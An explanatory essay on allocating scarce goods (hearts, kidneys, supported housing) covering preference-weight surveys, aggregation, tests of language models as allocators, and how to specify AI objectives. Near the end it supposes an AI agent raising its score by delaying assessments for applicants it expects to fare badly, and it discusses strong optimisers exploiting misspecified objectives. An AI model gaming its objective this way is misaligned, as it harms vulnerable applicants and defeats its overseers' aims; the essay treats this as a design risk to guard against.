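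Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare results for the whole US heart transplant system. Each question showed two options, each with six results. In one example, option B added 0.7 more years of life per donor than option A and meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it meant 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing, and it lowered the transplant rate in disadvantaged communities from 62.6% to 57.2%. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

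The method converts each result to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and assumes that people judge a policy by a weighted sum like the lung score, with weights that add up to 1. Every answer rules out some weights. Suppose there are only two results, life years and travel, and option B is 0.2 better on life years and 0.3 worse on travel. If w is the weight on life years, someone who picks B must have 0.2w ≥ 0.3(1 − w), so w is at least 0.6, which rules out 60% of the possible weights. The software chooses each new question so that the answer will split the remaining weights near their middle. After 30 questions it switches, if necessary, to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to reach a set level of precision if the answers are consistent.

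The weighted sum is partly a practical choice. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the only assumption about people's preferences is that more is better, the number of questions needed to find the best result could grow exponentially with the number of results considered.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, each answering 17 to 74 questions, with an average of about 40. The researchers averaged the respondents' weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 to imitate the best allocation possible with advance knowledge of every donor and patient, then tested it on records from April to December 2019.

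The table shows the average weights, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets, and the results of four policies. The "life years" policy gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most. "Hindsight" is the allocation with perfect foresight.

| Result | Weight | Current rule | Life years | Learned weights | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
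| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, type O or highly sensitised | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
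| **Value, as a share of hindsight** | | **0.66** | **0.92** | **0.95** | **1.00** |

### How far the heart results go

To check the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant 10 more questions, chosen at random. Participants' own weights predicted 75.8% of their answers exactly, or 80.0% when "too close to call" answers were excluded. Most of the misses were narrow, since accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers accepted any prediction within 0.1 of agreeing with the answer. No fixed set of weights could predict every answer if people sometimes contradict themselves, as they did in the kidney sessions.

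The researchers also tested whether language models could do better by using the written explanations that thirteen participants had given for some of their choices. Three models, gpt-5.4-mini, Mistral 7B and gpt-6-luna, received these explanations along with the person's earlier answers. The best result was 79.2%, from gpt-6-luna when it also had the person's weights, compared with 82.3% for the weights alone. The difference was four answers out of 130, so the two did about equally well. The explanations did not help the models find anything important that the weights had missed.

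Most of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.95 was possible without the learned weights. A policy that pursued only life years, and so needed no survey to set its weights, reached 0.92. The weights on other goals most clearly benefited disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate rose from 60.8% to 66.2%, while life years per donor fell by about 0.1.

Survival without a transplant had the second-largest weight, but that weight had little effect. The two options in the example question differed by about 14 percentage points on this outcome, while the four simulated policies differed by at most 0.3 points. Participants were trading off differences much larger than any of these policies could produce. The lung survey had a similar problem with one-year survival.

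The gain in life years also depends on predictions, since nobody can observe how long a recipient would have lived without the transplant. A policy that prioritizes patients with the highest predicted gains tends to pick those whose predictions are too high. Using the same predictions to score the policy makes its advantage look larger than it is. Like other allocation simulators, this one can't show how doctors would react to a new rule.

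The sample can't support a claim about what the public values. Even for the communities surveyed, the 0.37 weight on life years has a margin of error of about ±0.07. Patients, donor families and transplant staff might answer quite differently. The study also left out people who quit, on average after about eight questions. Still, the study shows that motivated people can give usable answers about a whole system in roughly 40 questions, which makes a larger survey practical.

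Asking about results also leaves out claims that don't show up in totals. For example, none of the six results captures the priority that past living donors get. Two policies can have the same totals but treat individuals very differently. A committee could use questions about results to set its aims, but it would still have to ask whether people accept the resulting ranking. It would also have to explain that ranking to a patient, which is harder with a neural network than with a published formula.

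### Combining people's weights

Averaging people's weights can hide disagreement. In the heart study, the average weight on transplants for type O and highly sensitised patients was 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16. Since no weight could be negative, a few people must have given these transplants a lot of weight and most gave them very little, so the average describes neither group well.

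A fixed formula also applies the same compromise to every case, so one group can lose every time. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study this in *The End Justifies the Mean*, using groups that want opposite things. Suppose 60% of people want patients who live near the donor hospital to come first, and 40% want patients from remote areas to come first. If the first group's weight on being nearby is +1 and the second group's is −1, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Any positive weight puts nearer patients first, so the formula ranks every pair of patients the way the 60% want, just as it would if the 40% had never been asked.

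Baharav and colleagues propose a standard of proportionality, under which a group making up 40% of the population, for example, should agree with at least 40% of the pairwise rankings over time. They prove that an average called the angular mean meets this standard under certain conditions. The angular mean treats each person's weights as an arrow and finds the direction with the smallest average squared angle to the arrows.

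To apply this to the example, we can add a second attribute, waiting time, that neither group cares about. The two groups' arrows are 180° apart. If the compromise is *a* degrees from the majority's arrow, we minimise 0.6*a*² + 0.4(180 − *a*)², which gives *a* = 72. Each group agrees with the compromise on a share of pairs equal to 1 − angle ÷ 180, where the angle is between its arrow and the compromise. That is 60% of pairs for the majority and 40% for the minority.

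But an arrow at 72° puts a weight of about 0.31 on being nearby and 0.95 on waiting time, so the formula gives each group its share mainly by ranking patients on something neither group asked for. A weight of −0.95 on waiting time would produce the same angles, so the formula could equally well favour patients who had waited least. A transplant committee could hardly defend either version by saying it was proportional.

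People's preferences are rarely exact opposites in the available data. Baharav and colleagues tested their method on the preferences of the 404 participants in the repeated kidney survey. The ordinary average and the angular mean were only about 1.2° apart, and both gave everyone more than their proportional share. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-served person got 30% of their proportional share under the ordinary average and 330% under the angular mean.

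However, the standard entitles a single person in a group of 404 to agree with only about 0.25% of the rankings, so it protects large groups with similar views but does almost nothing for a lone dissenter.

The proof also assumes that patients' attributes vary equally in every direction, which often isn't true in medicine. Suppose sicker patients always do worse after surgery, so a patient with urgency rating u has survival rating 1 − u. If 60% of people care only about urgency and 40% only about survival, the average score is 0.6u + 0.4(1 − u) = 0.4 + 0.2u. The sickest patient always comes first, and the 40% never get the ranking they want. The angular mean, which gives weights of about 0.81 and 0.59, produces the same ranking. A committee would have to try the combined weights on real patients to notice this.

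Another method, Proportional Sequential Borda, fills the ranking one place at a time and reduces a group's influence each time that group helps choose a patient. It did best in the tests with strong disagreement. But it has no fixed formula, so a patient's place would depend on who else was on the list and on which groups had helped choose the patients already ranked.

### Language models as allocators

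Language models pick up moral views from their training, so researchers have also tested what happens when a model makes the choice itself. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 or 2025 the same kinds of kidney cases that people had judged in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

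When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority. They agreed with it less on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependants, whereas most people favoured those with more.

The models also combined attributes more rigidly than people did. On the eight profiles from Freedman and colleagues, people usually put age ahead of drinking but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. In cases that divided people, the models gave more weight to expected years gained and hours of work after the transplant, while people cared more about waiting time and obesity.

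A model also gives nearly the same answer every time. Across 14 cases, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's choices. When given the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly every case and the models rarely did. If many hospitals consulted the same model, almost all of them would apply its view of a contested case, and nobody would see that people disagree about it.

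Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them further on decisions from 132 people who had each judged 40 cases. The models trained on each person's first 30 cases and predicted the other 10. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved in accuracy from 58.0% to 76.7%. A decision tree, a much simpler model made up of a short series of yes-or-no questions, reached 77.6% on the same data. For structured cases like these, a language model therefore had no advantage in accuracy, and a decision tree is far easier to inspect.

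Training also taught the models to flip coins roughly as often as people did, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided and had flipped.

### When models judge patients but don't penalise them

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 mostly newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in all. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, and the newest dated from April 2026. In each case, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that might have contributed to the illness.

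Models and people agreed almost exactly on whether such patients were responsible for their behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, while models using extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%. Most models nearly always chose to decide at random. The models also rated allocation based on behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

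There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the history, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the other patient about 20% of the time, compared with only 3.2% of people. Models were also much more lenient when a patient could not have known about the health risk, while people's ratings hardly changed.

This seems to contradict the finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their question with "flip a coin" as the random option, and the models still preferred it, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. They attribute it to how the patients differed. Their two patients were medically alike and differed only in past behaviour, which most of the models would not use, whereas patients in the earlier study differed in ways the models would consider, such as age. The two studies also used largely different models, so changes in training may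 explain some of the difference. In either case, a model's willingness to leave a decision to chance depends heavily on which reasons for choosing the question includes.

Whether the newer models are misaligned depends on the standard used. They disagree with most of the people surveyed, who came mainly from Western, educated populations. But the US kidney ranking gives no points for having avoided alcohol or tobacco, so on this question the models are closer to the official rule than most respondents are. Training the models to match the survey would make them better at predicting people's choices, but it would also teach them to penalise patients for drinking or smoking, which are not factors in the official ranking.

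## Writing an objective for an AI system that allocates scarce goods

Suppose a city has one vacancy in supported housing, where tenants get a home and regular help from staff, and wants an AI system to choose among three applicants. A model predicts how much harm the place would prevent for each applicant, measured as the expected reduction in serious crises such as emergency hospital admissions. All the figures are invented.

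| Applicant | Crises prevented in one year | Crises prevented in ten years | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.30** | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.5 | **0.79** |
| C | 0.10 | **2.0** | 0.67 |

A ranks first over one year, and C ranks first over ten years. To combine the two figures, the designers divide each by the highest in its column and average the results. A's score is 0.5 × (0.30 ÷ 0.30) + 0.5 × (0.6 ÷ 2.0) = 0.65. B now ranks first, although nothing about the applicants has changed.

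Equal weights make preventing 0.30 crises in the first year worth as much as preventing 2.0 over ten years, so they are less neutral than they look. The ten-year figure also includes the first year, so early crises count twice. B stays first as long as the one-year figure has between about 33% and 73% of the weight, so for these applicants, choosing to combine the two periods matters more than the exact weights.

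The scaling also means that the order of two applicants can depend on who else applies. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, would avoid 0.05 crises in one year and 6.0 over ten. The software now divides every ten-year figure by 6.0, and the scores become 0.58 for D, 0.55 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.33 for C. A has overtaken B only because D applied, so A would get the next place to open up. The designers can prevent this by fixing the scale in advance, for example by giving full marks for 2.0 or more. B would then keep first place, but the score would leave out most of D's benefit.

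### Scores already used for housing

Many cities already rank homeless people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in Los Angeles, which had 75,312 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them occupied. Applicants answer 35 questions and get a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Those who scored 8 or more used to join a queue for supported housing, with the highest scores first.

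White applicants tended to score higher on the questionnaire than others, and its creators have repeatedly said they did not design it to match people to housing. Los Angeles now uses the score to decide who is eligible rather than who comes first. Even an accurate vulnerability score would rank people by need rather than by how much they would benefit from housing.

The city's records also show why the choice of fairness measure matters. Black clients received supported housing at at least as high a rate as other groups, but they returned to homelessness much more often. An audit that checked only who got housing would have missed this large disadvantage. Johnston and colleagues note that a single policy is very unlikely to equalise both rates across groups.

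In interviews, 13 Los Angeles policymakers were open to AI matching if people stayed involved in the decisions, but they did not agree on a design. Elsewhere, at least one homelessness service already ranks people with a data-driven tool that uses government records instead of applicants' own answers.

### A specification for the housing place

The table continues the invented example. Each row gives an entry the city might write and the failure it guards against.

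| Item | Example entry | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent serious harm from homelessness without leaving any group almost no chance of a place | Programmers pursue an aim that nobody with authority chose. |
| Who may change it | The housing board, by public vote; the contractor may only correct errors | A software update settles a dispute about values. |
| Target and time horizon | Crises prevented over one year and over ten | A convenient period favours one age group, as the five-year limit in the UK liver score did. |
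| Inputs and known errors | Hospital and shelter records, with a flag for applicants who have none | Missing records look like low need. |
| Weights and rating scales | 50% each, with full marks fixed at 0.30 and 2.0 crises prevented | The order of two applicants depends on who else applied. |
| Hard constraints | Legal eligibility, and no placement that would put the applicant in danger | A high score outweighs someone's safety or legal rights. |
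| Tie-breaks and processing order | A recorded lottery among everyone within 0.05 of the top score; general places filled before reserved ones | The processing order cancels a promised priority, as it did in Boston's schools. |
| Exceptions and appeals | A panel that excludes the applicant's own agency decides within five working days | People whom the formula fits badly have no remedy, or the agencies that ask most often get the most places. |
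| Tests | Last year's applications run through the live software, with expected results written down first, then again with half as many places | Designers approve a simulation of a different rule from the one they launch, as happened with blood types for lungs. |
| Groups monitored | Everyone who sought help, by race, age, sex, disability and neighbourhood | The ranking looks fair because some people never reached the list. |
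| Triggers for revision | An investigation within 30 days if a group's share of places falls 20% below the forecast | Officials explain away each bad result as it arrives. |
| Redress | A letter to everyone affected, and restored priority for those still waiting | A corrected formula leaves the people it harmed no better off. |

The equal weights are a placeholder. The city could set the actual weights by asking people to compare results for the whole housing system, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart allocation.

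The test with half as many places is there because scarcity can widen gaps between groups even if the rule stays the same. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows this for strict priority between categories, as in the old lung rule. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. The high-need category contains 60 people from the first group and 20 from the second, everyone else has medium need, and there is no bias between the groups within either category. With 140 places, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second get one. With 80 places, the shares are 60% and 20%, so the ratio between the groups rises from 1.3 to 3.

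The city could instead set aside 60% of places for people with high need and 40% for those with medium need, which would keep the ratio near 1.4 in both cases. But with 80 places, 32 people with high need would not get a home while 32 with medium need would. The city would have to decide which result it considered worse.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Even a careful specification will leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract, which is also incomplete. The parties can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of the things they care about. They may also leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. The paper argues that AI objectives are incomplete for similar reasons, so designers should treat errors in them as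 routine and plan for them.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they also follow unwritten terms. In one example, someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because she could lose money or damage her reputation if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Similarly, if B's violent former partner lived in the building, a housing caseworker would not offer B the place, even if the rules didn't cover that situation. Software that saw only the two predictions would still offer it to B.

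Economists have also found that a weak reward for a measurable task can work better than a strong one if the strong one would draw effort away from something nobody can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary instead of paying them by test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. A city can easily measure how quickly it fills empty homes, but not how well each home suits its tenant. If it rewards speed heavily, it should expect worse matches, whether people or software make them.

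A modern language model might handle the vase better than a robot trained only on boxes, because it has learned a lot about ordinary norms. It would probably object to placing B near the former partner if the case notes mentioned him. But a language model can fill gaps with values that the city did not choose. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that all 11 models it tested favoured justice over the other three principles of medical ethics, and that they mostly took justice to mean equal distribution. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were reluctant to penalise patients for past behaviour when allocating not only kidneys but also lung cancer treatment and hip replacements. A city that wanted housing to go where it would prevent the most harm would have to instruct the model explicitly, then test whether it complied.

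### Why stronger optimisation makes an omission costlier

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose objective includes only some of the things a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can get more of one thing only by giving up another. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every valued thing missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the robot can trade it for a little more of something in the objective.

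They also argue that the person eventually ends up worse off, but Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this requires a different condition from the one they gave. Suppose a person values two goods, x and y, equally, and resources limit the amounts to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The person starts with 3 of each, a total of 6. An optimiser that cares only about x ends with about 4.25 of x and none of y, so the total falls to about 4.25. If the person had started with 2 of each, the total would have risen slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Neth concludes that the person ends up worse off if some good missing from the objective matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for reducing it to its minimum.

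The same example shows why a weaker optimiser can be safer. If x and y both start at 3, spare resources allow x to rise to about 3.58 without reducing y, which brings the total to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Further increases in x reduce y by more than they add to x. Stopping early would therefore leave a gain, but an optimiser that kept increasing x would undo it and then push the total below its starting value of 6.

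*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems with a fixed objective based on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. Limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount under these conditions avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

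Even a small error in an objective can lead a strong optimiser to a very bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a railway example in which two switches can be set in four ways, one of which makes two trains crash. The AI agent values three of the settings exactly as people do but gives the crash the highest value. In a test on randomly chosen settings, the agent's values would match people's 75% of the time, yet a strong optimiser with those values would choose the crash every time. The example proves that such an error is possible, but not that it is likely. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as choosing at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one. The lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores has a similar effect on a small scale.

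A ranking rule can do only limited damage because it only orders applicants. An AI agent that also schedules assessments, writes case notes and negotiates with landlords has more ways to raise its score. If its objective were to maximize crises prevented per place, it could delay assessments for people it expected to do badly in any home. The city would therefore need to limit the agent's actions as well as its objective.

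### How far the comparison with organs and schools holds

Organ allocation and school assignment rules are narrow, published, and slow to change, and staff can often refuse a result. A learned or general-purpose AI system may have none of these features.

If a system has no readable weights, a committee can't debate them one by one as the lung committee did. It can still debate the purpose, compare results for different groups and offer redress, since none of these requires looking inside the model. People can also learn a lot by changing one input at a time. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used an online calculator to discover the effect of age after the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand the score.

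This kind of test requires stable answers. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by comparing them in pairs. When the same model ranked the same households twice, the correlation between its rankings was only 0.03 to 0.48. The rankings also had almost no relation to the city's official scores. The records were confidential, so the researchers used models small enough to run on their own computers. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

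A city can check a model it plans to use in two ways. It can count circular judgments, in which the model puts household 1 ahead of 2, 2 ahead of 3, and 3 ahead of 1. It can also repeat the whole ranking and see how much it changes. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that a model can pass one check and fail the other. Of three small models tested on housing and emergency-room records, Llama made the fewest circular judgments in all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable. Neither check detects a model that is consistently biased.

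Designers can avoid part of the problem by using a learned model only for predictions and a published rule for the allocation. The design that Johnston and colleagues showed to the Los Angeles policymakers roughly takes this approach. A model assigns each person to one of three queues, for supported housing, short-term rent assistance or services alone. Each queue is first come, first served, so people can find out their place in line. Most of what organ committees have learned about setting and explaining rules would still apply, although the assignment to queues would need the same scrutiny as a score.

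A general-purpose model may also help allocate several goods at once. If it misjudges a family's need for housing, it may make the same mistake about their benefits and their child's school place. Each agency might see only a small error, even though the family lost out three times. A separate specification for each good is still useful, but someone also has to track how the same people fare across agencies.

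Organ rules usually change after consultation and a board vote, while a software company can replace a model overnight. The city can't hold a public debate before every update, but it can let only the board change the system's purpose and require each new version of the model to pass fixed tests. One test should rank a stored set of applications again and require an explanation for every large change in their order. David Robinson, who studied the kidney rule, recommends annual reports and public audits, according to Stanford HAI. A yearly report would come too late to be the main safeguard for a system that changes every week.

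A system that keeps learning from its own decisions gets data on how tenants do after they get a place, but never on how the rejected applicants would have done in one. If it wrongly predicts that a certain group will do badly, it will house few of them and collect little evidence of its mistake. The lottery among near-ties would help here too, by giving places to some people whom the model ranked slightly lower.

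Transplant teams can refuse an organ, and caseworkers can add what they know about a household. Pokharel and colleagues' 2025 paper cites earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes chose less vulnerable households for intensive help, and those households gained more from it. But software can also influence the people reviewing its recommendations. In an experiment described in the same paper, 458 members of the public chose between homeless households. Seeing risk predictions moved undecided participants towards households that were likely to do well and away from those at greatest risk. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgment before they see the score, and they need enough time and authority to reject it.

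### Whether to predict at all

Narayanan and colleagues argue that decisions about people often should not rest on predictions. Their clearest example is jailing defendants before trial for what they might do, based on forecasts barely better than a coin flip. They find prediction more plausible for organs, because health outcomes are easier to forecast and someone has to choose quickly among thousands of deserving patients. Housing falls between the two. A city is offering help rather than punishment, but how people will fare once housed is hard to predict, and researchers have found that the VI-SPDAT poorly predicts who will become homeless again.

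Narayanan and colleagues object more broadly that prediction favours aims that are easy to calculate. A committee would not want to decide how much priority a patient should lose for drinking, but it may readily accept a formula that maximises years of life because the formula seems to come from the data. They don't necessarily oppose that aim, but they want a democratic process to choose it first. The housing example has the same bias, since preventing crises is easier to measure than giving someone a stable home after years of bad luck.

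Scarce goods need some rule, as a reader commented under the article, but queues and lotteries are rules that require no prediction. The reader also noted that the UK's older liver score was a statistical formula too. These points are a good answer to anyone who objects only to complicated formulas.

If A, B and C had equal chances in a lottery, the housing place would prevent an average of about 1.37 crises over ten years, compared with 1.5 if it went to B and 2.0 if it went to C. Choosing B, who wins on the combined score, would therefore prevent only about 10% more crises than a lottery, even if every prediction is exactly right. With weaker predictions the gain would be smaller, and the city would still have to collect sensitive records and handle appeals. Before adopting the model, the city should test it against a lottery among eligible applicants and use the lottery if the difference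 is too small to justify the record collection and appeals.
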